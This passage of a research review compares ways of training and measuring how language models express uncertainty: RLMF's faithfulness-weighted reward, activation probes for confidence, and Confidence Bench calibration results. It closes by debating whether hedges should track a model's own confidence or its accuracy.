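*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* describes a method, RLMF, that includes both standards in training. The model writes a confidence score after each sentence. For every question, the training procedure samples 32 responses and reinforces those with higher rewards. If a one-sentence answer has a stated confidence of *w* and an intrinsic confidence of *c*, and *y* is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward is:

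12 × (1 − (*w* − *c*)²) + (1 − (*w* − *y*)²) + *y* + points for correct formatting

The first term rewards faithfulness and the second rewards calibration. If *c* and the answer's chance of being right, *a*, are fixed, the expected reward is highest when *w* = (12*c* + *a*)/13. For the history questions, this gives *w* = 92%, which is only 3 points below the model's own confidence but 32 points above its accuracy. Equal weights would give 77.5%, halfway between the two. So when faithfulness and calibration conflict, the reward favours faithfulness almost entirely.

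RLMF adds another incentive by having the model predict, during training, how faithful its scores are. When a response is more faithful than the average response to the same question, the training procedure multiplies its credit for faithfulness by a number between 1 and 2. The number is higher when the prediction is more accurate.

The researchers trained the models on PopQA alone and tested them on ten question sets. The next table gives average results for the two 8-billion-parameter models, including a version trained with the same rewards but without the multiplier. The faithfulness column gives cMFG\*, for which higher is better, while a lower Brier score is better.

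| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama, without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama, RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3, without the multiplier | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3, RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Both models ended up better on both measures than they started. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3 after another model turned the numbers into hedges. But for Llama, adding the multiplier increased faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84 and worsened the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26. Choosing training questions by the model's own assessment of its faithfulness, instead of at random, had a similar but smaller effect, raising faithfulness from 0.78 to 0.84 and worsening the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.26.

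These Brier scores also compare accuracy with intrinsic confidence, so they don't show whether the stated numbers or the final hedges are calibrated. They do help show whether the floor is still there. The Brier score of a calibrated signal can't exceed average accuracy times one minus average accuracy, which is 0.24 for Llama after RLMF. Llama's actual score is 0.26, so its intrinsic confidence is still miscalibrated. The excess implies a root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy of at least 13 points, compared with at least 34 points for the original model. Qwen3's score is too low for this test to show whether a gap remains.

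RLMF therefore limits the trade-off without removing it, and the researchers call the trade-off inherent. But in a preliminary version trained and tested on PopQA, removing the calibration reward made both measures worse: faithfulness fell from 0.65 to 0.62, and the Brier score rose from 0.51 to 0.56. This is one comparison with small differences, but it fits the table for the history questions, where some changes in wording improve both.

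### Reading confidence from internal states

Another possibility is that models contain better information about their accuracy than their words or samples convey. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations without changing the model. They trained it to predict whether each of the forecaster's answers would be right.

On 3,020 responses, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities the model stated. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The probe's estimates were close to the observed accuracy at all levels. The probe also had a lower ECE on two sets of questions unlike those used in training, with 0.064 against 0.089 for sports news and 0.140 against 0.178 for news from Al Jazeera.

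Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the probe recovers well-calibrated confidence that the model distorts when it states a probability. The AUROCs don't support that conclusion very well, because the probe (0.756) was no better than the stated probabilities (0.758) at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe's advantage was in the scale of its probabilities, which it had learned from graded answers. Platt scaling fitted to the same grades might have improved the stated probabilities just as much.

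In a separate test on competition mathematics, the researchers did recalibrate the stated confidence of a model already trained to be calibrated. The recalibrated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe had a higher AUROC (0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative).

GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, shows the strongest sign of unused information. The probe raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.78 and lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.102. The AUROC gain remained after the researchers removed responses whose reasoning had already revealed a probability. For the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the gain was no longer statistically significant after a similar check.

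A hedge based on a good probe could improve calibration without hiding anything the model's internal states reveal. Whether the hedge is faithful depends on the definition. Suppose a probe gives the history answers a 60% chance of being right, while 95% of the samples agree. Wording that conveys 60% confidence matches the probe's estimate and the accuracy, but scores only 0.65 for faithfulness to the samples. The conflict disappears only if the evaluator accepts the probe's estimate as the model's own confidence, which is debatable when the probe learned to interpret the activations from graded answers.

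### How well recent models state their chances

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts that a model has no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times.

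Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Older Google models scored better, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

Accuracy also affects these scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer. Varying its confidence lowered that score by 0.04. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% for every answer. Varying their confidence lowered that score by 0.10, more than twice as much, although Gemini had less room to improve because it was more accurate. A single volunteer is also weak evidence about people in general.

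The unknowable questions show the opposite conflict. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that many models stated 25% confidence in these answers, as expected for a pure guess, but were right more often than that. If a model is guessing, 25% may describe its state fairly, but it understates the model's accuracy. Comparing the three answers to each question would roughly show how stable the guesses were. Without a check like this, the benchmark measures calibration but not faithfulness.

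### Which standard should govern

People usually read an answer to learn something about the world. If they should act only when an answer is at least 80% likely to be right, wording that sounds 95% sure will lead them to act on all the history answers, and 40% of those will be wrong. It doesn't help them that the model would have repeated each mistake. A system that routes doubtful answers elsewhere also needs the chance of error, which is the main reason ffrench-Constant and colleagues give for measuring calibration.

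In their 2026 paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues argue that the model's own confidence should come first. A model can report only what is available to it, and in the studies they reviewed, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.85. They compare a model to a doctor, whom people trust for distinguishing a diagnosis from a hypothesis rather than for knowing everything. On this view, a confident error is an "honest mistake", and the remedy is to give the model more knowledge.

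Faithfulness also has the practical advantage that it can be measured without an answer key. Measuring calibration requires grading the model's answers to similar questions, and it isn't always obvious which questions to use. A question about a rare side effect might belong both to a group of drug questions, which the model answers with 85% accuracy, and to a group of questions about rare conditions, which it answers with 60% accuracy, so it's unclear which number the wording should convey. Measuring faithfulness avoids this choice because it concerns only the particular answer, though the evaluator does have to choose a temperature and a prompt.

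The argument from access is weaker than it appears, because a model can convey that 40% of its history answers are wrong without identifying which ones. Graded examples can establish that error rate, and training or a later correction can make the model's wording reflect it.

For wording that readers will act on, accuracy should take priority wherever there are enough relevant grades to estimate it. Medical advice is the clearest case, because patients often can't check an answer and may take "I'm confident" to mean the advice is probably right. Evaluators should test such wording on the kinds of questions patients ask, using a proper scoring rule instead of FD, which can reward excessive caution.

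A response could also say separately that the model gives this answer consistently and that its answers to similar questions are right about 60% of the time. Both statements could be accurate, because the floor applies to a single probability. Researchers would need to test whether readers keep the two facts apart or remember only the one that sounds more confident.

Auditing gives a stronger reason for wording to reflect the model's own confidence rather than its average accuracy. An auditor may want to know whether a model conceals its uncertainty, including on open scientific questions that nobody can grade. If a wrong answer sounds 95% sure and 95% of the model's sampled answers agree with it, the auditor should look for missing or false knowledge. If only 40% agree, the wording also overstates the model's confidence. Adjusting all wording to match average accuracy would make these two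 failures harder to tell apart.

Routing answers to a human reviewer depends mostly on discrimination. If reviewers can check the least confident fifth of the forecasts, the probe and the stated probabilities should catch about the same number of errors, because their AUROCs are almost equal. Calibration matters if reviewers instead check every forecast below 60%. Forecasts stated at 75% would then skip review, although fewer than half of them were right.

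Better discrimination would save reviewers a lot of work. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, an AUROC of 0.71 meant withholding 52% of right answers to reach a 5% error rate. An AUROC of 0.85 would lower that share to about 28%, and only an AUROC of 0.95 or above would bring it below 5%. A routing system would send those right answers to reviewers instead of losing them. The system can also use a probe's number directly, so the wording can be chosen to suit the reader.
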